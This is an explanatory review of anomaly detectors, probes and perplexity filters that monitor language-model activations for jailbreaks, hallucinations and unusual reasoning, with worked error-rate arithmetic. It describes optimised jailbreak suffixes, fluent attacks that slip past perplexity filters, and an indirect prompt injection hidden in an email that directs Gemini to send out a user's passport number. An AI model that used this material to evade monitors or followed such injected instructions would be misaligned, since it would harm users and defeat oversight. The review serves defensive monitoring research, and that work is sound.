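# Anomaly detection on language model activations for jailbreaks, hallucinations and unusual reasoning

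## Activations, anomaly scores and false alarms

Anomaly detection flags cases that look unlike the ones a system normally handles. For a large language model, a detector gives each request or answer a score that rises as the case looks less familiar, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The score can be based on the text alone or on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply.

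Since 2023, researchers have used such detectors to look for three kinds of failure. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the source the model was working from. In unusual reasoning, the output may look ordinary, but the model reached it through an internal process it does not normally use. Detecting such outputs is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers cannot list every failure of these three kinds in advance, but a detector fitted only to normal behaviour might not need a list. The main question about these methods is how well they work and how many false alarms they produce.

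### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, lay out what happens to them in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then works on these vectors (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a second part, the MLP, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it in, so that after layer l the vector equals the original one plus everything added so far:

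hₗ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₗ

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Most detectors use activations from the residual stream. A 500-token conversation in an 80-layer model produces 40,000 of them, so a detector's designers must choose which to use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of 80 and compared several ways of pooling activations across tokens, such as averaging them or keeping only the last. A detector that uses an activation from the end of the prompt can block a request before the model writes anything, while an activation from the end of the reply carries information about what the model went on to do.

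Reading these vectors takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them to answer. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, timed it on a laptop graphics card. A pass through a model with half a billion parameters took 20.7 milliseconds, extracting the activations added too little time to measure, and scoring them took 0.43 milliseconds. The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, estimate that a guard model with four billion parameters needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation as a small classifier that reuses activations. But whoever runs the detector needs access to the model's internals while the model runs, which outside customers usually lack. Replaying a finished conversation through a second model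 to obtain activations requires a full extra pass.

### From a reference set to an alarm

The builder of an anomaly detector chooses a reference set of examples to treat as normal, fits a mathematical description to that set, scores each new case by how poorly it matches the description, and picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

Llorente-Saguer's detector is about as simple as the recipe gets. Its reference set is 200 harmless instructions. For each one it takes the activation of the last token at a chosen layer, and from the 200 vectors it computes the single direction along which they vary most. Every activation makes some angle θ with that direction. A bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, fitted to the 200 angles, then supplies the score for a new prompt, which up to a constant is

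s = (θ − μ)² / 2σ²

Angles that are too small score as high as angles that are too large, so the builder doesn't need to know in advance which kind harmful prompts will produce. The detector is fitted without harmful prompts, but Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by checking which one best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Many "normal data only" detectors use similar information about anomalies at some stage.

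A more common description keeps the whole vector. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation a from a reference set with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ is the square root of

(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much normal cases vary along it. A deviation of 3 units counts as 1 in a direction where the reference set has a standard deviation of 3, and as 6 where the standard deviation is 0.5. Some detectors first pass the activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and then measure distance using those features. Others use perplexity instead of activations. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

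Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set the threshold t in the standard way in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They score safe conversations that were not used for fitting and choose t so that only a fraction α of them score above it. With α = 0.01, one safe conversation in a hundred sets off the alarm.

### Error rates and rare failures

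That fraction is the false positive rate, the share of normal cases that a detector flags at a given threshold. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that it flags at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

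A detector can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the low false positive rates that matter. Suppose 40% of attacks outscore all normal traffic, and the other 60% outscore only the lowest 95% of it. The AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector finds only the first group, so its recall is 40%. McKenzie and colleagues saw the same problem in practice with classifiers for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Their best classifier rivalled medium-sized language models on AUROC but found only 43% of the cases at a 1% false positive rate. Some papers instead report the false positive rate at 95% recall, which shows how often a detector would flag normal traffic if it were set to miss almost nothing.

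Then there is the rarity of the thing sought. Take a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary requests, which comes to 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,089 alarms in total, fewer than 1% are real. For any detector, the share of alarms that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of bad cases in the traffic, R the recall and F the false positive rate. When π is tiny, F decides nearly everything. Perfect recall would lift the real share in the example only from 0.89% to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would lift it to about 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could afford one false alarm in roughly 11,000 ordinary requests.

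A classifier's false positive rate may be higher in deployment than its builder intended. Guan and colleagues set the thresholds of four activation classifiers to give 1% false positives on calibration data, but the rates on test data ranged from 2.5% to 6.8%. At 6.8%, a million requests would produce about 68,000 false alarms.

How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. A detector that blocked users outright at these rates would be intolerable. McKenzie and colleagues instead propose using a detector that needs little computation as a first filter and having a larger language model examine the cases it passes on. A false alarm then uses some extra computation, but no user notices. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the example would end with 81 attacks caught and about 100 false alarms. Independence is an optimistic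 assumption, though, because a request strange enough to confuse one detector may well confuse another.

### Normal data or labelled failures

An alternative to modelling normality is to collect examples of the failure and train on them. A probe is a small classifier of this sort. In its simplest, linear form it learns a vector of weights w and a constant b from labelled activations, and computes

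p = σ(w · a + b)

where σ here is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes back to a diagnostic use: researchers trained them to find out what information a network's hidden states held, and only later turned them into safety monitors. Guard models belong on the same side of the divide, since they too learn from labelled failures, though they work from text.

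Feng and colleagues distinguish probes, which test whether a conversation is safe, from anomaly detectors, which test whether it resembles anything in the training data. A probe will catch a new failure if that failure shifts the activations in the same direction as the labelled ones did. A detector fitted to normal data works only if the new failure lands away from the reference set and harmless traffic stays close to it.

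In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue that anomaly detectors rest on a safer assumption than probes do. They point out that changes in harmless traffic hurt both kinds of detector, but a probe also needs its unsafe examples to stay representative, and attackers have good reason to try attacks unlike those examples. The argument is fair, but a probe usually does better on failures that resemble its labelled examples. The line between supervised and unsupervised detection is also less clear than the labels suggest, because someone still has to choose the settings of a detector fitted to normal data.

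That difficulty predates chatbots. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers, measuring how far an image's internal features lay from the nearest class the network had learned. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, their detector flagged 90.9% of unfamiliar scene photographs while accepting 95% of ordinary images; the best earlier method flagged 45.6%. But they had tuned the detector on a sample of those same scenes, and when they tuned it on artificially perturbed images instead, it flagged 56.6%. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found another problem, this time with models that estimate the probability density of images. After training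 on photographs of animals and vehicles, these models assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to their own training images. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the photographs. By 2022 other researchers had applied the distance score to the hidden activations of text models, where the same doubts apply.

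### Novelty and harm

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data to which a model or detector was fitted. Whether an input is harmful depends on its consequences, so an out-of-distribution input can be harmless and a harmful input can resemble the fitting data.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, at least for attacks. It argues that jailbreaks and similar prompts are out-of-distribution "by definition" because they must deviate from natural language to work. That describes some attacks well, such as those that append gibberish to a request, but it does not obviously describe an attack written as a short story in good English. A plainly worded request for a poison recipe is also ordinary English, and it counts as unusual only if the reference set excludes such requests. Hallucinations fit the definition even less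 well. A wrong date appears in the same kind of sentence as a right one, and inventing a date is not unusual for a model that often does so.

A new kind of failure can also produce activations that resemble familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The classifier had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. In larger networks, restricting the distance to the most informative directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those directions differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, and finding them required examples of the images to be detected.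 The problem may be milder in a language model, which is trained on text of every kind and so has reason to represent far more distinctions than a three-class image classifier, but it still occurs. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model and found that extremely flattering replies, a failure absent from its training data, lay along the same line as the ordinary safe and unsafe conversations.

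Harmless conversations can also set off alarms when they are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili and tested them on a guard model combined with a Mahalanobis detector. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the combination flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced that to 7.6%. This fix requires few examples, but it comes after the false alarms and depends on somebody reading the flagged conversations and correctly judging them harmless. That judgement is harder for unusual reasoning, since a model may reach an answer in an unfamiliar way by exploiting a flaw in the task or by finding a better method.

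## Perplexity filters for adversarial prompts

The simplest jailbreak detectors measure only how improbable a prompt's text is, without using activations. Researchers turned to them in 2023, after attacks appeared in which a program wrote part of the prompt. The program starts with a harmful request that the model would refuse and appends a suffix, typically of about 20 tokens. It then changes the suffix over hundreds of steps, keeping changes that make the model more likely to comply.

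Nothing in that search rewards readability. Only a tiny fraction of all possible 20-token strings are sentences, so a program that picks tokens purely for their effect on the model almost always ends up with a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. Language models assign such strings very low probability, because they learned to predict text that people actually wrote. A perplexity filter uses that probability as its anomaly score. For a prompt x of t tokens, the perplexity is

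PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the scoring model gave to token i after processing the tokens before it. The quantity −log p is the token's loss. A token with a loss of 3 had a probability of about 5%, and one with a loss of 9 had a probability of about 0.01%. The filter's builder needs sample prompts to set the alarm threshold, but the description of normal text comes ready-made from the scoring model's training.

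### Dilution and windows

Because perplexity averages over tokens, a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. For example, a 100-token prompt might contain 90 tokens of ordinary text with an average loss of 3 and 10 tokens of gibberish with an average loss of 9. The average loss is (90 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 100 = 3.6, so the perplexity is e^3.6, or about 37. Without the gibberish it would be e³, or about 20. Many harmless prompts have a perplexity as high as 37. With these losses and a threshold of 1,000, the filter would not flag the prompt until gibberish made up about 65% of it.

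A windowed filter avoids this by cutting the prompt into short stretches, computing the perplexity of each, and using the highest value as the score. In the example, a 10-token window that covers exactly the gibberish has a perplexity of e⁹, or about 8,100. The score depends heavily on the size and position of the windows. If the gibberish straddles two windows, with five tokens in each, the average loss in both is 6 and the score drops to about 400. A 20-token window that contains all ten gibberish tokens and ten ordinary ones gives the same result. Very short windows can cause false positives, since a single rare surname can fill one. A long harmless prompt also has many windows, and a high score in any one of them can get the prompt flagged.

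*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* extends perplexity filtering by evaluating each token separately, using the surrounding tokens as context.

### The filters of 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, as the scoring model. They scored 1,407 prompts from an attack program, 79 jailbreaks that people had written by hand, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Every one that they counted as a real attack was above 200. (They set aside prompts that still ended in the row of exclamation marks from which the program starts.)

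The problem was ordinary prompts, some of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. Code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols and words from other languages all raised the score, particularly in messages of a word or a short phrase. The first tokens of any text are hard to predict because little comes before them, and in a short message they make up most of the average. For some one-word messages, such as "continue" and "thanks", the calculation gave no valid number. These words are clear in a conversation, but the filter scored each message without the ones before it.

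Attack prompts, by contrast, were long, since each consisted of a full request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two numbers, the perplexity of a prompt and its length in tokens. They compared it with a plain threshold using the F₂ score,

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is precision, the share of alarms that are real, and R is recall. The formula gives recall more weight, on the view that missing an attack is worse than stopping a harmless prompt. The best plain threshold was about 1,000 and scored 87.2%. The classifier scored 94.2%. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

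These scores imply just one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts, well below the rate of one in 11,000 at which half the alarms in the earlier example would be real. But one false alarm is too few to establish a rate, and the ordinary test prompts came from the same seven sources as the training prompts. A perplexity threshold relies on the general tendency of gibberish to have high perplexity, whereas the classifier with length added learned from labelled examples how long the prompts from one attack program tend to be.

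Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain and windowed filters on five chat models of about seven billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of these requests through and left the model's own training to refuse them. The windowed filter, which used 10-token windows and a threshold from the same collection, caught every machine-generated attack on all five models. The plain filter missed 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the others.

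Both filters also stopped many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from about 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues summarise this as about one prompt in ten and call it "untenable" to drop that many. One likely reason is that the threshold came from a narrow set of requests, while everyday instructions vary much more in form. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms. Typical suffixes scored so high that it might have lowered recall only slightly, at least against the attacks of that year.

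Jain and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the filter and tries to keep perplexity low. Almost all such attacks could pass the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Attacks with perplexity this low succeeded about as often as the harmful request with no suffix. In 2023, the search programs could rarely find a suffix that was both low in perplexity and effective. Jain and colleagues left open whether better programs would change this.

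### Google's tests on Gemini

An attack written in fluent language has ordinary perplexity, so a perplexity filter has nothing to detect. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference fluency makes for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model retrieves for its user. In the tests, an email contained instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved email, so the rest of the conversation did not dilute the attacker's text.

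Google tested three automated attack methods, one that produces unreadable strings of tokens and two that produce readable prose. The filter's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless emails. On early versions of Gemini 1.5, it detected 75% of the unreadable attacks on the smaller model and about 69% on the larger, but none of the readable attacks on either. Shi and colleagues compared window sizes and found that 20 tokens gave the best balance, detecting about 90% of unreadable attacks at the same false positive rate.

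The results for Gemini 2.0 look much worse, partly because Shi and colleagues here report how often each attack method's most successful text worked. Without defences, the best unreadable text succeeded in 98.6% of test cases. With a perplexity filter set to a 1% false positive rate, the best one still succeeded in 97.8%. A filter can block most unreadable texts and leave that figure almost unchanged if one effective text gets through. Detection rates averaged over many attacks are the right measure of how well perplexity separates two kinds of text, but the best single attack matters more for security because an attacker can reuse it.

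The two methods that produce readable text gave mixed results on Gemini 2.0. The best text from one succeeded in 99.8% of cases with the filter and 100% without it. For the other, the filter reduced the success rate from 96.8% to 65.4%, though Shi and colleagues found no notable spikes of perplexity in either kind of readable text. They also ran all three attacks against the model with the filter already in place, and the best success rates ranged from 62% to 75%. Two of the three methods did worse than when their attacks were developed without the filter, possibly because the filter gave their search a poor signal. These lower rates offer defenders little reassurance, since attacks developed without the filter had already got past it.

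All these false positive rates come from emails. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and could cause many false alarms, and that a single threshold or window size may not suit every topic. They did not measure the effect, but the GPT-2 scores from 2023 are consistent with it. Such a filter would work particularly badly in a programming assistant, because much of the harmless traffic is code. Separate thresholds for code and prose might help, but the system would first have to classify the text, and many prompts contain both.

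Shi and colleagues point out that the model already computes the token probabilities, so the method may take as little compute as reading activations does.

### Perplexity as a baseline in 2026

Researchers have since combined perplexity with guard models and used it as a sign of hallucination, but as a stand-alone prompt filter it now serves mostly as a simple baseline that new defences should beat. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the filter with several alternatives against five attacks. On Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, it cut the success rate of the classic gibberish suffix from 80% to 3%. The other four attacks succeeded 69% to 95% of the time without the filter, which lowered none of those rates by more than 3 percentage points. It did slightly better on two other models, where it cut the success rate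 of one of the four by 14 to 17 points.

Lin and colleagues' own detector adds noise to the numerical form of a prompt and checks whether the model then refuses it. They reasoned that a successful jailbreak is fragile, so a small disturbance should bring back the refusal. On Vicuna-13B this reduced the five success rates to between 0% and 26%, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless prompts. The method doesn't depend on how the prompt reads, but it may need to run the model dozens of times to check one request, while a perplexity filter needs a single pass.

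Perplexity filters also produce many false alarms. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that one filter accepted 88% of harmless prompts about writing, reasoning and general knowledge, while the guard model LlamaGuard accepted 98%. The filter's 12% false positive rate is close to what Jain and colleagues found three years earlier. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them, which is sensible because the filter takes little compute. But those defences would have to examine 120,000 of every million harmless requests, and they would not receive the fluent attacks that the filter let through.

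*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a harder test. It uses 1,012 prompts with machine-made suffixes, many of them fluent, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. On Llama 2 7B, the perplexity of the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.46. This result shows that the matching worked, but it is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. It also confirms that harmless prompts with the same perplexity as attacks are easy enough to find in public collections, here a set of multilingual questions and a set of general instructions.

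Their alternative uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was before it saw each token:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) log p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. Perplexity depends on the token that actually came next, whereas entropy depends on how many continuations were plausible. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that optimised suffixes often raise entropy and keep it raised, even when the text is fluent. Their detector takes its idea of normal from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that precede each user's message. It computes the median m and a measure of spread s of the entropies there, and then keeps a running total over the user's message:

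Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ − m)/s)

The total starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a limit. If entropy stays half a unit of spread above the median for 40 tokens, the total climbs to 20, even though no single token stands out. A single token 5 units above the median adds only 5, and the total falls back toward zero if the following tokens are below the median.

On Llama 2 7B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.88. Its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. It also beat the windowed filters on the five other models tested. About 80% of its alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with between 17% and 46% for the windowed filters, so even when those filters flagged an attack, the alarm often came from another part of the prompt.

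The improvement is real, but the error rate is still high. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a detector that caught 82% of the attacks and flagged 18% of the harmless prompts would have an F1 of 0.82. The detector needs no training, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues used labelled attacks to choose its threshold, so their results don't show how well it would work without examples of the failure it is meant to catch.

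In August 2026, Chen, Yin and colleagues still included two perplexity filters among the ten baselines for a new detector of indirect prompt injections, in *Beyond Over-Refusal*. They criticise separate filters of this kind for not taking context into account. An instruction to forward a message to a certain address is probable English, and it is harmless from the user but dangerous inside a web page. Their detector looks for signs of an instruction in the model's activations while the model processes the retrieved text, and combines the evidence from several layers.

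## Distance and density scores fitted to normal activations only

An attack written in fluent English can have ordinary token probabilities and still change what the model computes. Detectors fitted only to activations from harmless traffic are meant to detect that change. They score a new activation by how far it lies from the normal ones or by how rarely normal ones occur near it. The same scores can also help detect hallucinations, flag answers that a model produced for unusual reasons, and supplement guard models.

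### Layer and token

The builder must first choose which activations to use. In their September 2026 experiments with sparse autoencoders, Chen and colleagues let each model write its reply and then took the residual-stream activation of the last token. They used a single layer in the middle or later part of the network, reasoning that features relevant to safety have formed by that depth but the model hasn't yet narrowed its representation to the next word. They did not tune this choice. When they later refitted one of their detectors at eight layers of LLaMA3-8B, its AUROC on jailbreaks was 0.956 at layer 25, the one they had used, and 0.799 at layer 24. The comparison is biased towards layer 25, because they had chosen the detector's other settings for that layer. On Gemma 4 26B, though, the layer they had used reached only 0.828, and a much earlier one reached 0.963. Without labelled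 attacks, a builder could not have known which layer was better.

The choice of token also matters, because activations at the end of the prompt may give only weak evidence of a jailbreak. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of three open models during jailbreaks and found that at the end of the prompt they often overlapped with those of harmless requests. The activations moved away from the harmless ones as the model wrote its answer, and on Llama-2-7B this took more than 37 tokens. TrajGuard's score is the distance to a harmless reference set minus the distance to a set of 10,000 malicious instructions, so it needs labelled malicious examples as well as normal data.

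### The Mahalanobis distance

Fitting the Mahalanobis distance means estimating the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ from the reference set. The entry of Σ for dimensions j and k is the average of (aⱼ − μⱼ)(aₖ − μₖ) over the reference examples. The distance formula uses the inverse of Σ.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, uncorrelated and with a mean of zero, and the reference set had a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The distance of a new activation a is then

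D(a) = √[ (a₁/2)² + (a₂/0.5)² ]

The point (4, 0) scores 4/2 = 2. The point (0, 2) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it scores 2/0.5 = 4 because normal activations vary much less in that direction.

The distance also picks up unusual combinations of values. If both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores about 1.0 and the point (1, −1) about 4.5. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is ordinary on its own, but the two dimensions nearly always rise and fall together in the reference set.

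If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution and D is the Mahalanobis distance from their mean, D²/2 equals the negative log density plus a constant, so ranking cases by distance or by density gives the same order. In d dimensions D² averages about d, so most normal activations lie far from the mean. With 4,096 dimensions, most have a distance of around 64 and almost none have a distance near zero. Ganguly and colleagues converted 10,000 harmless texts to vectors of 1,024 numbers and similarly found that most lay in a thin shell around the mean. A raw distance is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the distances of other normal examples.

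### Why the covariance needs regularising

The hard part is estimating Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when activations have 4,096 dimensions. A reference set of 200 examples varies along at most 199 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,897 others and the estimate of Σ has no inverse. With more examples than dimensions, the estimate normally has an inverse, but its smallest variances tend to be too small. The formula divides by these variances, so noise in those directions can dominate the score.

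The usual remedy for variance estimates that are too small is to add a small constant λ to the variance in every direction. This replaces the covariance matrix Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. If a direction has an estimated variance of 0.0001 and a new activation deviates from the mean by 0.1 along it, the deviation adds 0.01/0.0001 = 100 to the squared distance without the constant, but only about 1 with λ = 0.01. This prevents a false alarm if the variance was small only because of sampling error, but hides an anomaly if normal activations really do vary that little.

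How much λ matters depends on the amount of data. Chen and colleagues fitted on about 165,000 activations per model, and the smallest λ they tried, 10⁻⁵, worked best on all six models. They also fitted a separate covariance to each cluster of similar examples, which left far less data for each estimate. In that setup, a λ of 10⁻³ gave AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.81, and most models did best at the largest value, 10⁻¹.

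### Mixtures, neighbours and boundaries

A single mean and covariance describe a single cloud of points. Traffic to a chatbot includes code, small talk and medical questions, which may form separate clouds with the overall mean in the empty space between them. A Gaussian mixture fits several clouds at once and scores an activation by −log p(a), where

p(a) = w₁N₁(a) + w₂N₂(a) + … + w_K N_K(a)

Each N is the density of one Gaussian cluster, and each weight w is the share of the reference set that belongs to that cluster. The builder has to choose the number of clusters, K.

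The local outlier factor doesn't assume that normal activations follow a bell curve. It compares the density of reference examples around a new activation with the density around that activation's nearest neighbours. If the neighbours are about 1 unit away from the new activation but only 0.25 from their own neighbours, the factor is roughly 4. A value near 1 is normal. A detector using this factor can therefore avoid flagging an activation that is far from its neighbours in a region where normal examples are always sparse.

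A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the reference set and scores an activation by how far outside the boundary it falls. The builder sets the fraction of reference examples that may lie outside and how closely the boundary follows the data.

### Tests on six models

Chen and colleagues tested several of these methods on six models with 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters. For each model, they collected about 206,000 activations from safe exchanges, fitted the detectors to 80% of them and held out the rest. The safe exchanges covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday instructions, and included the safe portions of three safety benchmarks. The unsafe portions of those benchmarks supplied about 314,000 test cases, consisting of requests for harmful content (BeaverTails), hateful language (ToxiGen) and attacks generated by eight methods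 (HarmBench).

The table shows percentage recall at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over the three categories. FreqMask-KM and LearnedMask-LoRA are the detectors that Chen and colleagues built on sparse autoencoders. The probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

| Method | Ministral 8B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
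| Mahalanobis | 45.8 | 40.9 | 45.8 | 42.1 | 64.1 | 26.4 |
| Gaussian mixture | 66.4 | 38.1 | 63.9 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| One-class SVM | 69.4 | 18.5 | 25.2 | 56.7 | 51.2 | 21.7 |
| FreqMask-KM | 67.5 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 53.5 | 26.4 | 28.7 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 68.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 | 64.2 | 35.9 |
| Supervised probe | 96.4 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 87.6 |

On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the Mahalanobis distance found between 41% and 64% of unsafe cases, and the probe found between 91% and 96%. The gap looks smaller in AUROC, which was 0.84 to 0.91 for the distance and 0.97 to 0.99 for the probe. The probe had the advantage of training on the kinds of harm it was tested on, so its results are an upper bound for known failures and don't show how well it would detect new ones.

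A 5% false positive rate is also high for most uses. If 100 in a million requests were attacks and recall was 46%, roughly one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

No method fitted to safe data was best on every model. The one-class SVM ranked first on Ministral but last among the methods in the table on LLaMA3, a model of the same size. Someone with only normal data could not tell which of these methods suited a given model.

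### Scoring with a sparse autoencoder

The detectors that Chen and colleagues designed rest on the idea that activations have thousands of dimensions but use few of them at a time. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the safe activations. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then tries to reconstruct a from z. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of the 16,384 entries, called features, to zero. On four of the models they counted the active features, and an average input used between 48 and 227.

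FreqMask-KM then groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters according to their features, using the standard k-means algorithm, and stores the centre of each cluster. It also makes a list M of the features that are active most often across the whole safe set, keeping between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model. To score a new activation, the detector converts it to features, finds the nearest cluster centre c, and adds up the absolute differences over the listed features:

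s = Σⱼ |zⱼ − cⱼ|, for j in M

A high score means that the input differs from the safe examples it most resembles. LearnedMask-LoRA uses the same kind of clusters but learns a separate list of features for each one. On four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster. Its score is the adapted autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activation.

Chen and colleagues argue that this works because similar inputs share the same few features. They found that about 18 to 41 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 90% of the variation in the typical cluster. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of safe examples needed to identify the right features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The theorem is about how accurately a detector captures the safe data. As they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that unsafe inputs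 fall outside the region the safe data occupies.

In practice, FreqMask-KM and LearnedMask-LoRA did only slightly better than older methods. Their AUROCs, averaged over the five larger models, were 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance. A version of FreqMask-KM that picked the most frequent features separately in each cluster, which seems closer to the theory, had an AUROC of only 0.790. Restricting the score to the listed features raised AUROC by 0.12 and 0.09 on the two largest models but made almost no difference on the others.

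One of their checks may explain why. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe inputs activated nearly the same listed features and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them. Among the features this detector examines, unsafe inputs do not seem to activate a separate set.

### Unfamiliar harmless topics

In the main tests, the held-out safe cases came from the same sources as the reference set. Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that the detectors had not been fitted to: about 10,000 sentence-completion exercises and 44,000 conversations with a helpful assistant. The AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning that the detector tended to score unsafe inputs as more normal than harmless ones. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe cases, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text, depending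 on the model.

The test is harsh because unfamiliar text made up more than half of the harmless cases, probably a larger share than a deployed system would see at any one time. But neither topic is unusual, and ordinary conversation with an assistant is one of the main uses of these models.

The detector also had poor recall in this test, finding between 0% and 30% of the pooled unsafe cases at the same threshold. The table weights each category equally, whereas pooling gives larger categories more weight, which may explain part of the difference.

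Labels repaired most of the damage. Chen and colleagues labelled 1% of the unsafe cases, about 3,100, and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, about 540. They then left the detector as it was and rescaled its score s separately in each cluster c:

g = αs + β

with α and β fitted to the labels in that cluster. Clusters with few labels stay close to a common setting fitted to all the labels together. One rescaling for the whole detector would have achieved nothing, since it would have left the order of the cases unchanged. With a separate one for each cluster, the AUROC of FreqMask-KM rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, and it flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. Even around ten labelled examples of each kind brought the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89.

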